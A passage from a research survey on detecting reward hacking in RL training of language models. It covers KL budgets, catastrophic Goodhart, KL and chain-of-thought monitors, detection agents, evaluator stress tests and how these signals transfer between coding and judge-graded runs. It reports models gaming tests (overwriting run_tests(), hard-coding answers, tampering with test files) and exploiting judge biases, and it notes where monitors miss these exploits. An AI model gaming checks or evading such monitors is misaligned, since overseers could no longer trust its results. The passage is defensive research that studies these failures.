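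Quality again rose and then fell with distance from the starting model. The 2022 formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, although a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well. With loose budgets, most policies peaked after about a quarter of one pass through the data, so a developer who waited until the end of that pass would usually have missed the peak.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how well a response's length alone predicted the change in its probability under the policy. The link was stronger under small KL budgets and in smaller models. They suggest that a policy that can change only a little relies more on simple features. If so, a tight budget may limit total drift but direct a larger share of it into crude habits such as writing longer responses.

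### What a rare exploit costs

All of these curves describe gradual changes in average quality. The budget has to be judged separately for an abrupt takeover. If a behaviour's share of responses rises from p to q, the KL divergence must be at least

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The policy's KL divergence from the starting model equals this amount if the policy changes only how often it uses the behaviour. The table applies the formula to the running example, in which the exploit starts at 1 in 10,000 and its log-odds rise by 0.2 per step.

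| Exploit share | Steps before or after half of rollouts | KL cost (nats) | Rise in KL per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23 before | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 11 before | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0 | 3.9 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 11 after | 8.0 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 23 after | 9.1 | 0.03 |
| 100% | – | 9.2 | – |

A complete takeover uses 9.2 nats, which is less than half of a 20-nat budget and within the range that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls healthy. It also fits within the 9.9 nats from the example with 100,000 comparisons. An exploit that starts a hundred times rarer, at one in a million, would still use only 13.8 nats.

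Tightening the budget restricts honest improvement as well as the exploit. A limit of 3 nats would cap the exploit at about 40% of responses if the policy used the whole budget on it. Under the scaling law with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the same limit would also give up a quarter of the gain available from honest improvement.

Drift uses much more of the KL budget than a sudden exploit does for the same amount of harm. In the earlier example of 30 over-rewarded features, each feature goes from 10% of responses to 50%, which uses 0.51 nats. If the features are independent, the total is about 15 nats for a proxy-gold gap of 0.24. The exploit opens a gap of up to 1 for 9.2 nats, which is up to about seven times as much harm per nat. A budget that is reasonable for limiting drift can therefore be useless against an exploit.

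The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly points out that some changes, such as a sycophantic tone, add little to the total KL.

### Why a penalty cannot single out the exploit

A KL penalty has a related weakness when rewards are pass or fail. The policy that best trades reward against KL multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(R/β), where R is the response's reward and β is the penalty coefficient, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Every passing response therefore gets the same multiplier, whether it is an honest solution or an exploit.

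When the policy cannot solve a prompt honestly, only the exploit passes. The table shows the exploit's share at the optimum, again for a starting share of 1 in 10,000.

| Penalty weight β | Exploit share at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% |

A penalty weight of 0.2 would hold the exploit to 1.5% of attempts, but it would do the same to an honest solution that the starting model finds once in 10,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning is valuable partly because it can make rare successes common, as in the robot-sorting puzzles of Sun and colleagues. A penalty strong enough to suppress a rare exploit would also prevent much of this learning.

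The formula is more reassuring for prompts that the policy can already solve. If honest attempts pass 20% of the time, the exploit starts at only 0.05% of passing responses and keeps that share at the optimum for any β. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this result as a baseline and shows why real training departs from it. A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns on one prompt changes its behaviour on the others.

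They trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted one wrong answer per problem. At the start, 12.8% of the rewarded responses were wrong, and by the formula that share should not have changed. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, the share fell to 2.5%, because the other problems penalised that answer. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, the share ended at 16.0% on average but varied widely between runs. At a learning rate three times higher, it rose by 60 percentage points on average.

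An exploit such as overwriting run_tests() works on every prompt, so it resembles the wrong answer that the checker always accepted. The policy can learn the exploit by training on prompts it can't solve legitimately. Because the same parameters produce its answers to every prompt, it can then also use the exploit on prompts where legitimate attempts would have passed.

### Errors with heavy tails

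Kwa and colleagues proved a more general limit on what KL can guarantee. Their result concerns heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Very high rewards are then rare, but less so than under a normal distribution.

If the starting model's rewards have a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for any target reward, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. This theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it does in ordinary language-model training. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the reward and true quality has a light tail, such a policy can earn a very high proxy reward while its true quality is no better than the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being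 a good measure when it becomes a target.

The proof builds the policy by choosing a high reward t and raising the probability of getting more than t to 1/t. Those responses then add at least about 1 to the average reward, whatever t is. The KL divergence from the starting model shrinks as t grows, so a large enough t gives the same gain with almost no divergence. If the starting probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, for example, the divergence is about 0.08 nats at t = 100, 0.013 nats at t = 1,000, and 0.002 nats at t = 10,000.

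This trick is impossible with light tails, because a limit on KL then limits the average reward, and the gain disappears as the KL approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error has a light tail and is independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without bound as the penalty weakens. They acknowledge that independence probably doesn't hold in practice, as it doesn't in the earlier case of padding.

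The theorem shows that harmful policies exist near the starting model, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. When they searched for inputs with extreme scores, the best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

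Pass/fail tests and rubrics scored from 0 to 1 cannot have heavy-tailed rewards, because their rewards have a maximum. An exploit must therefore be frequent to raise the average much. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy within K nats of the starting model can change the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most √(K/2). But limiting the change to 10 percentage points this way would require a budget of 0.02 nats, and above 2 nats the bound rules nothing out. The heavy-tail theorem therefore matters most for unbounded reward models. For tests and rubrics, the more practical problem is that rare exploits need little KL divergence.

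### Runs in which KL surges

Some collapses are visible in the KL. In the judge-graded run of Zhao and colleagues, where the model ended up writing solution openers, the KL surged as responses shrank and looked very different from the KL of a healthy run. A developer watching the curve might have caught the exploit.

The developer would have seen the takeover, but probably not much before it happened. In the two-option model, the KL rises each step by about

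c × (current log-odds − starting log-odds) × q(1 − q)

where c is the growth in log-odds per step. In the running example, this is largest about one step after the exploit reaches half of rollouts. When the exploit is at 1%, with 23 steps left, the KL is rising by less than 0.01 nats per step. A surge of this kind confirms that something has taken over, and comes too late to prevent it.

Shorter responses can also exaggerate a surge in KL per token. If responses shrink from 500 tokens to 25 while whole-response KL stays at 5 nats, KL per token rises from 0.01 to 0.2 nats. The curve then partly measures response length, which is easier to monitor directly.

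A policy can collapse without a surge in KL. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems without reference answers. When they rewarded the policy for being confident in its own output, it collapsed into confident repetition and the KL spiked. When they rewarded it for agreeing with the most common answer among its own rollouts, it ended up giving the same trivial answer to every problem, with accuracy near zero. The KL stayed low in that second run, so a KL alarm that would have caught the first collapse would have missed this one.

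### The rate of change

An alarm on the rate of change in KL might react sooner than a limit on the total, since the exploit adds its first nat long before the budget runs out. But noise in the KL estimates can hide the change. Suppose ordinary learning has already moved the policy 4.5 nats, so that each step's estimate has a standard error of 0.19 nats. The difference between two steps then has a standard error of 0.27 nats, and an alarm set at three standard errors needs a jump of 0.8 nats. The exploit never adds more than 0.46 nats in one step, so this alarm would probably miss it.

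Comparing the KL at each step with a longer baseline works better. If the developer corrects for the usual upward trend and the exploit's KL adds to the KL from other changes, a rise of three standard errors is 0.56 nats. The exploit causes a rise that large when it appears in 9.5% of rollouts, 11 steps before it appears in half. A jump in the pass rate gives the same warning and requires nothing extra.

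Unlike a pass-rate alarm, the KL alarm doesn't depend on how often honest attempts succeed, so it can still detect an exploit that mostly replaces programs that were already passing. With an honest pass rate of 80%, a pass-rate alarm would not go off until 38% of rollouts used the exploit, whereas the KL alarm would still go off at about 9.5%.

It would also produce more false alarms, because other problems can cause the same rise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists four causes of a spike: a learning rate that is too high, reward hacking, a policy that settles on one response template, and a single bad batch. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty, so even a healthy run would eventually exceed a fixed limit on the rate.

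### KL on selected tokens

Most of the noise comes from tokens that have nothing to do with the exploit. Ye and colleagues measured KL separately on final-answer tokens and reasoning tokens. In the runs that rewarded agreement, KL rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens. When they stopped updates to the answer tokens, the collapse did not occur, which supports their view that the problem began there. They used the KL curves to explain the collapse and did not test them as a warning signal.

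Suppose all the KL that an exploit adds falls on a short span that normally contains a fiftieth of the response's KL, or 0.09 nats out of 4.5. The standard error for that span is about 0.027 nats. By a rough calculation, an alarm set three standard errors above the span's normal KL would go off when 1.9% of rollouts exploit, about 20 steps before half of them do. An alarm on the whole response's KL would give 11 steps of warning. The span alarm would therefore be among the better alarms for a sudden exploit.

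However, the developer has to know which span to watch. In mathematics, the final answer is an obvious choice. In a coding task, the policy could tamper with a test file, return an object that compares as equal to anything, or copy the expected outputs, and each of these would show up in a different span. The developer could track many spans separately, but each one adds false alarms. If the developer already knows where an exploit would appear, a text search for it is simpler and gives slightly more warning.

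### Whether coding runs still use a KL term

A KL penalty is no longer standard in training with automatic checks. Li, Pandey and Chen say that such training often uses a small KL term or none. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), by contrast, presents the penalty as part of the usual objective, and Ye and colleagues include one in theirs. Experiments on reward hacking also differ in whether they use a penalty, as the set-ups of Deng and colleagues and of Lyu and colleagues showed.

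There is a reasonable case for leaving out the KL penalty. It slows the discovery of rare honest solutions, and there is only weak evidence that it protects gold reward better than early stopping. Removing it also avoids running the starting model on every rollout.

A developer who removes the penalty can still log the KL by running the starting model once over a sample of rollouts, without generating new text. In a judge-graded run, the KL indicates roughly how close the policy is to the distance at which gold reward peaked in the previous run, so the developer can schedule more gold evaluations as the policy nears that distance. In a coding run, a low KL does not justify skipping the other checks.

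## Which signals carry over between coding and judge-graded training

A developer whose alarm works on coding runs may want to use it on judge-graded runs too. The method carries over if the same kind of measurement works after the developer refits it on judge-graded data. The threshold carries over if the old alarm level still catches exploits without many more false alarms. A trained detector carries over if it distinguishes exploits from honest responses in the new setting without further training.

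One of these can hold without the others. Suppose a probe scores exploits at about 0.8 and honest programs at about 0.2 in coding runs, and the developer sets the alarm threshold at 0.5. In judge-graded runs, the same probe might score exploits at 0.4 and honest responses at 0.1. The trained detector has carried over, because it still ranks exploits above honest responses, but the threshold hasn't, because no exploit reaches 0.5. AUC measures only the ranking, so a high AUC in a new setting doesn't show whether the old threshold works there.

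### Eight detectors on six judge-graded runs

The best comparison of detectors on judge-graded training uses CHERRL, the environment in which Wang and colleagues rewarded one known quirk per run. They tested three kinds of detector on the six runs in which the policy adopted the quirk. None had access to the quirk bonus separately from the rest of the score.

The simplest monitors were two chain-of-thought monitors that followed a fixed routine. At each of 16 evenly spaced steps, they read three responses with the policy's reasoning and judged that step on its own. One was also given the training score. The second kind of monitor was Claude Code, a general coding agent that could open the logs and write its own analysis scripts. Wang and colleagues ran it with four models. The third was the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), which they built for this task and ran with two models.

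The table gives the step each detector identified as the start of exploitation. V stands for the instruction-following tasks (VerInstruct) and H for the medical ones (HealthBench).

| Detector | V self-praise | V lexical | V format | H lexical | H tone | H self-praise | Total error (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference onset | 478 | 116 | 301 | 91 | 68 | 460 | – | – |
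| RHDA, Qwen3.5-plus | 482 | 132 | 383 | 86 | 75 | 454 | 120 | 0 |
| RHDA, Qwen3.5-397B | 489 | 157 | 385 | 76 | 83 | 459 | 167 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 490 | 220 | 341 | 96 | 91 | 474 | 198 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 463 | 218 | 437 | 93 | 68 | 446 | 269 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus | 470 | 151 | 121 | 110 | 90 | 450 | 274 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku | 490 | 150 | 331 | 100 | 101 | 158 | 420 | 0 |
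| Fixed monitor | 332 | 169 | 283 | – | – | – | 217 in three runs | 3 |
| Fixed monitor with score | 290 | 190 | 263 | – | – | – | 300 in three runs | 3 |

The better version of RHDA was off by 120 steps in total. The format run accounts for 82 of those, although the estimate for that run still lies within the range of possible onsets. The total error is 11 steps when measured from the nearest edge of each run's range.

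Both fixed monitors missed all three medical runs, and access to the score did not help. They used about a sixteenth as many tokens as RHDA, so the comparison is uneven. But the small sample is unlikely to explain the misses, because the quirks were common late in those runs and several of the sampled responses should have contained one. A friendly closing or a reassuring remark looks normal in medical advice. It becomes suspicious only when it appears in far more responses than before, which a monitor that judges each step separately cannot detect.

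The general coding agents did not miss any runs, but the accuracy of their dates varied widely. With Opus, Claude Code was 8 steps off in one run and 180 in another. With Haiku, it dated one run 302 steps too early because it treated longer responses as the cause. Repeating the search would not have exposed these mistakes, because Claude Code with Anthropic's models gave similar dates each time. Across repeated trials on four of the runs, its dates typically varied by 7 to 14 steps, compared with about 8 for RHDA and more than 100 for the fixed monitors.

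It is less clear that RHDA's special procedure beats a general agent. With the same underlying model, Qwen3.5-plus, RHDA was off by a total of 120 steps and Claude Code by 198. All of that difference comes from the V lexical run, where Claude Code was 104 steps late and RHDA was 16 steps late. Across the other five runs, Claude Code was slightly closer, off by a total of 94 steps compared with 104 for RHDA.

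### How the detection agent searches

RHDA first reads responses from early, middle and late in the run. It picks a feature that seems to have become more common, then writes code to count it at more steps. The counts show between which two steps the feature's share rises, and the agent samples more densely between them. Before it reports a date for the rise, it checks that the feature was rare earlier and still appears in high-scoring responses afterwards. If no candidate passes these checks, the agent should stop without an alert.

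In one search of the H lexical run, the agent noticed the closing phrase "feel free", measured how often it appeared at several steps, narrowed the range and reported step 91, which is exactly the reference onset. A development version with an older model compared only the first and last checkpoints of the V lexical run. It correctly concluded that the policy was exploiting the judge, but because it didn't narrow the range, it dated the onset to step 631 instead of 116. RHDA made similar mistakes in several runs when Wang and colleagues allowed it only a few tool calls.

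A method can date a change correctly and still misidentify its cause. With the larger Qwen model, RHDA dated the change in the H self-praise run to within one step but attributed it to a formatting template. A developer who then corrected the judge's preference for templates would have left the real bias in place.

The detectors also ran after the fact, on logs that extended well past the onset, so these errors don't measure how much warning a developer would get. A developer could run the agent every ten steps on the log so far, which would be affordable at about five cents a search, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. Early in a takeover, the agent would have fewer late responses to compare with the early ones.

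Even an agent that always found the exact onset might give little warning. By definition, the onset comes only once the average bonus reaches a threshold of 0.08 to 0.12, when 16% to 24% of responses already have the quirk. In the running example, an exploit at that level reaches half of all rollouts 6 to 8 steps later.

The thresholds are also open to objection because someone had to choose them. In Wang and colleagues' study, five authors labelled 120 responses from four of the runs without knowing which step each came from. They agreed closely on whether the quirk was absent, emerging or dominant (Krippendorff's alpha 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that people can recognise the quirks consistently, but it does not confirm the onset steps.

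All six runs also used the same small policy, and each had only one injected bias, whereas a real judge has many at once. In the earlier example of drift, an agent that compares early and late responses could well find the 30 phrases that spread. But it would also find every harmless change of style, and it has no gold reward to tell them apart. Because the comparison has no healthy run, the rate of such false alarms is unknown.

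### The Evaluator Stress Test

A developer can also look for exploitation by changing a response and scoring it again. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) do this in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. They change a response's form but keep its content, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. If the score falls, the judge was rewarding the form.

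They make five such rewrites of each response and keep the length within 5%. Let F be the average drop in the score. They also make five rewrites that keep the form but paraphrase the text or extract its key information, and C is the average drop for those. The test statistic is

G = F / (F + C)

plus a tiny constant in the denominator. The test flags a response when G exceeds 0.6. In one example, an honest summary had F = 0.08 and C = 0.15, so G was 0.35. Another summary, repetitive but full of headers and bullet points, scored 8.2 out of 10 with the judge and 5.1 with human raters. It had F = 0.31 and C = −0.12, so G was about 1.6 and the test flagged it.

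The second set of rewrites is the weaker part of the design. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning should hardly change the score of a good response, so C can be small for honest work too. When C is negative, G can fall outside its intended range of 0 to 1. If F = 0.31 and C = −0.40, for example, G would be about −3.4, and the test would pass a response whose score depends heavily on its form.

Akter and colleagues combined this test with other detectors and evaluated the combination in two domains. In classical reinforcement learning, where agents play video games or control simulated robots, it had 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes. For language models trained against a judge, they report 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall on 1,200 labelled cases. These figures match the result for a single set-up, summarisation with GPT-4 as the judge, and elsewhere the paper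 gives lower overall figures of 71.7% and 75.2%.

The classical reinforcement learning work also used a different set of six detectors. Some of them compared the proxy reward with the true reward, which developers often cannot measure during training.

In the language-model runs, the alarm came a median of three checkpoints before human raters stopped preferring the policy's responses. That is a long warning in a ten-checkpoint run, though the number of training steps it covers is unclear. The median may overstate how much warning live monitoring would give. In two runs that the paper describes, the alarm came at checkpoints 3 and 4, but the live-monitoring protocol reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and raises no alarms during them.

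Akter and colleagues count a component as transferring between classical reinforcement learning and language models if it keeps at least 90% of its performance without modification. By that standard, they conclude that tracking the correlation between proxy and true scores transfers directly, with an AUC of 0.821 in classical reinforcement learning and 0.798 with language models. The rewrites had to be redesigned, because they change physics settings in games and headers in responses. The alarm threshold did not transfer either, since a drop in correlation of 0.5 triggered the alarm in games, compared with 0.15 and 0.12 for the two judges.

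Thresholds carried over between policies that trained against the same judges. With settings chosen on Llama-3-8B, the F1 score was 0.732 for that model, 0.741 for Mistral-7B and 0.727 for Qwen-2-7B.

None of these experiments involved coding. Rewriting the form of a program would reveal little, because tests ignore comments and variable names. The closest equivalent is to run the same program under different conditions, as Hu and colleagues did with their strict evaluator.

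The form test also misses most content errors. Akter and colleagues built 150 cases each of confident invention, agreement with the user's mistakes, and made-up citations. The form test alone caught 12% to 18% of them, while tracking the correlation with human scores caught 67% to 71%. The correlation is the more general signal, but it requires human scores, or a good substitute, throughout the run.

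### The studies closest to a direct test

No study from 2026 appears to have run the same detector, unchanged, on both test-scored coding runs and judge-graded runs and measured its lead time in each, though three studies come close.

Wong and colleagues tested whether the method carries over. They trained the same policy with the same algorithm on coding, on biographies scored partly by a judge, and on medical chat, where the policy could earn half the reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. They monitored every environment with an activation probe and a judge model. For each environment, they trained a new probe on relevant data and set its threshold to flag 5% of honest responses. They had to set the judge monitor's threshold with data from the environment itself because they found it hard to calibrate any other way, which suggests that the threshold would not have carried over.

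Lessons from the coding runs helped improve the design of monitors for the other two environments, and some of these monitors kept exploitation at its level before training. Because the monitors penalised exploits during training, the results do not show how early they would raise an alarm.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) had six language models classify 5,021 finished transcripts from six public sources, using the same instructions and the same cut-off of a 50% probability of reward hacking. The two best models, Qwen 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, were right on about 95% of the cases that involved padding and other tricks of style. They were right on 91% and 92% of the cases that involved passing a check without solving the task, such as by hard-coding answers. One threshold therefore worked fairly well for both kinds of exploit.

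At this threshold, the same two models were 13 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two sources of long transcripts from agents using tools than on the other sources. Quan and colleagues caution that the sources differ in many ways besides length and tools. Still, moving from short to long transcripts may be a bigger change for a detector than moving from code to prose. A weaker model, GPT-5 Nano, wrongly flagged 35% of honest transcripts at the same threshold, so a new detector needs a new threshold even when the transcripts stay the same.

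They also trained a small model as a detector on five of the six sources and tested it on the remaining one, holding out each source in turn. It ranked transcripts better on five of the six held-out sources, and the average AUC rose from 0.859 to 0.895. On the other source, AUC fell from 0.869 to 0.729. The average log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, more than doubled. Training can therefore improve how a detector ranks unfamiliar transcripts while making its scores less suitable for a fixed threshold.

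Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of a trained detector in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. Their "auditor" is a small network that reads a reward model's activations and estimates whether a response is an exploit. They trained auditors on sycophancy, on excessive length and on code that games its tests. Auditors had an average AUC of 0.82 in the domain they were trained on. When they were trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, the AUC was 0.75 to 0.77. Between code and either of the other two domains, it was only 0.55 to 0.62, not far above guessing.

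Even a poor detector can reduce gaming somewhat. When Beigi and colleagues used the auditor trained on sycophancy to lower the reward for suspicious programs, the gaming rate fell from 61.3% to 48.2%. With the auditor trained on code, it fell to 19.6%. Learned reward models scored the outputs in all three domains, so the code runs differed from ordinary coding training, which uses tests for scoring.

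### Auditing a grader before training

A developer can also try to predict which exploit will take hold before the run starts. Lyu and colleagues did this for pass/fail judges with a quantity they call exposure. In a step of 256 rollouts, it is

exposure = 256 × p × a

where p is the share of the starting policy's responses that contain a degenerate pattern, such as a lone brace, and a is the share of those that the judge accepts. Exposure is the number of rewarded uses of the pattern that one expects per step. If one pattern appears in 4% of responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, its exposure is 6.1. A pattern that appears in 1% of responses and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. The method predicts that the policy will exploit the first pattern sooner, although the judge is more easily fooled by the second.

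In all 12 main runs that showed exploitation, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of them. The time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.9 took hold within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning the policy, because it produced them naturally in only 19 of about 175,000 responses.

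Exploitation occurred only on hard prompts, where a trick is often the only response in its group to earn a reward. Wu and Tang's coding runs showed a similar effect, so prompt difficulty affects exploitation with both kinds of grader.

The exposure method may not carry over as well to coding. A working exploit there passes nearly every time, so its exposure depends almost entirely on how often the starting policy uses it. That frequency did not predict the onset in the coding runs of Deng and colleagues, but those runs also differed in their training settings, which Lyu and colleagues kept fixed in their own runs. Coding runs with fixed settings would be a fairer test.

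In their later coding study, Beigi and colleagues forecast exploitation by asking checkpoints about programs that scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones. Nobody seems to have tried this with a rubric judge, where partial credit would make such large score gaps harder to find.

### Signals and cases compared

The table below covers four cases: a discrete exploit in coding, natural errors in test suites, a discrete bias in a judge, and diffuse drift under a judge. "Supported" means that an experiment found the signal responding as it should, "contradicted" means that an experiment found it failing, and "inferred" means that the conclusion comes from related evidence. Training did not make the natural test errors more common, so a good signal should not raise an alarm in those runs. Each mark rates the method after any necessary refitting.

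| Signal | Discrete exploit, coding | Natural test errors, coding | Discrete bias, judge | Diffuse drift, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in pass rate or average score | Supported: Hu and colleagues | Inferred to stay quiet: Zhang | Supported: Wang and colleagues | Contradicted: Yang and colleagues |
| Clusters of odd samples | Inferred to work: Deng and colleagues | Inferred to stay quiet: Zhang | Supported: Miao and colleagues | Inferred to fail: Mahmoud and colleagues |
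| Chain-of-thought monitor | Supported: Baker, Huizinga and colleagues | Untested | Contradicted in three of six runs: Wang and colleagues | Inferred to fail: Wang and colleagues |
| Agent comparing early and late responses | Untested | Untested | Supported, in hindsight: Wang and colleagues | Untested |
| Change of form | Untested | Untested | Contradicted for errors of content: Akter and colleagues | Supported for errors of form: Akter and colleagues |
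| Proxy and gold reward moving apart | Supported: Hu and colleagues | Supported, the gap stayed flat: Zhang | Supported: Wang and colleagues | Supported: Yang and colleagues |
| KL penalty or budget | Contradicted: Beigi and colleagues, auditing study | Untested | Supported, but late: Zhao and colleagues | Supported: Gao and colleagues |
| Audit before training | Contradicted for timing: Deng and colleagues | Supported: Zhang | Supported: Lyu and colleagues | Untested |

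Some of these marks are judgement calls. The judge-graded runs of Akter and colleagues count as drift here because several habits, including padding, bullet points and hedging, grew together while the judge's agreement with human raters slowly declined. Miao and colleagues found their clusters in runs with learned reward models, not rubric judges.

### Does the shape of the error matter more than the domain?

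Carry-over plausibly depends more on the type of reward error, discrete or gradual, than on whether the task is coding or judge-graded. It may also depend more on how reliable and easy to get the gold labels are. If so, a signal should behave similarly for a discrete exploit in coding and a discrete bias in a judge, but differently for gradual drift.

Jumps in the score fit this pattern. They accompany discrete exploits under both kinds of grader, but Yang and colleagues found that the training reward did not show the decline in their drifting runs. Comparing proxy with gold reward works in all four cases, so the main question for that signal is the cost of the gold labels.

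Gold labels are often cheaper in coding than in judge-graded training, since a strict test run usually costs less than a strong judge, but there are exceptions. Lyu and colleagues trained against judge models but got their gold labels from a simple rule, so a developer could check such a run at every step, as in coding. Gold labels in coding can be unreliable, as Zhang's faulty extra tests showed. Khalifa and colleagues warn that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking, and they count only confirmed cheating. These exceptions favour the thesis, although none of the experiments varied the cost or quality of gold labels while holding the reward error constant.

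The chain-of-thought results count against the thesis. Monitors did well in coding but missed half of the judge-graded runs, even though both cases involve discrete exploits. This is probably because tampering with tests takes some planning, while adding a friendly closing takes none. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that monitors also failed in coding when the policy could copy a leaked solution. The thesis therefore needs a third factor, the amount of reasoning an exploit requires.

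The cells for natural test errors and judge drift are harder to reconcile with the thesis. Both involve many small errors with no single exploit behind them, but the proxy-gold gap stayed flat in Zhang's coding runs and grew in the judge-graded runs of Yang and colleagues. The thesis can still hold if the shape of an error also includes whether the policy can learn to produce it and whether it earns partial credit. But partial credit is much more common in judge-graded training than in coding, so this broader definition depends partly on the domain.

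In the auditing study by Beigi and colleagues, a KL penalty removed about 40% of the training-induced increases in sycophancy and length, but only about a quarter of the increase in code gaming. These proportions were nearly the same in all three models tested. Code gaming was the only one of the three behaviors that involved coding, and it had the most abrupt onset, so this comparison also leaves unclear whether the domain or the suddenness explains the difference.

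The evidence from trained detectors gives the thesis little support. These detectors carried over well between sycophancy and length, even though the two exploits developed differently. Sycophancy emerged late, after proxy and true reward had risen together for a long time, while in the length case true reward peaked early and then declined. The same detectors did little better than chance on code. Transfer seems to depend more on what a detector has learned to recognise than on how quickly the exploit grows, so a developer who moves one between coding and judge-graded runs will probably need to retrain it.
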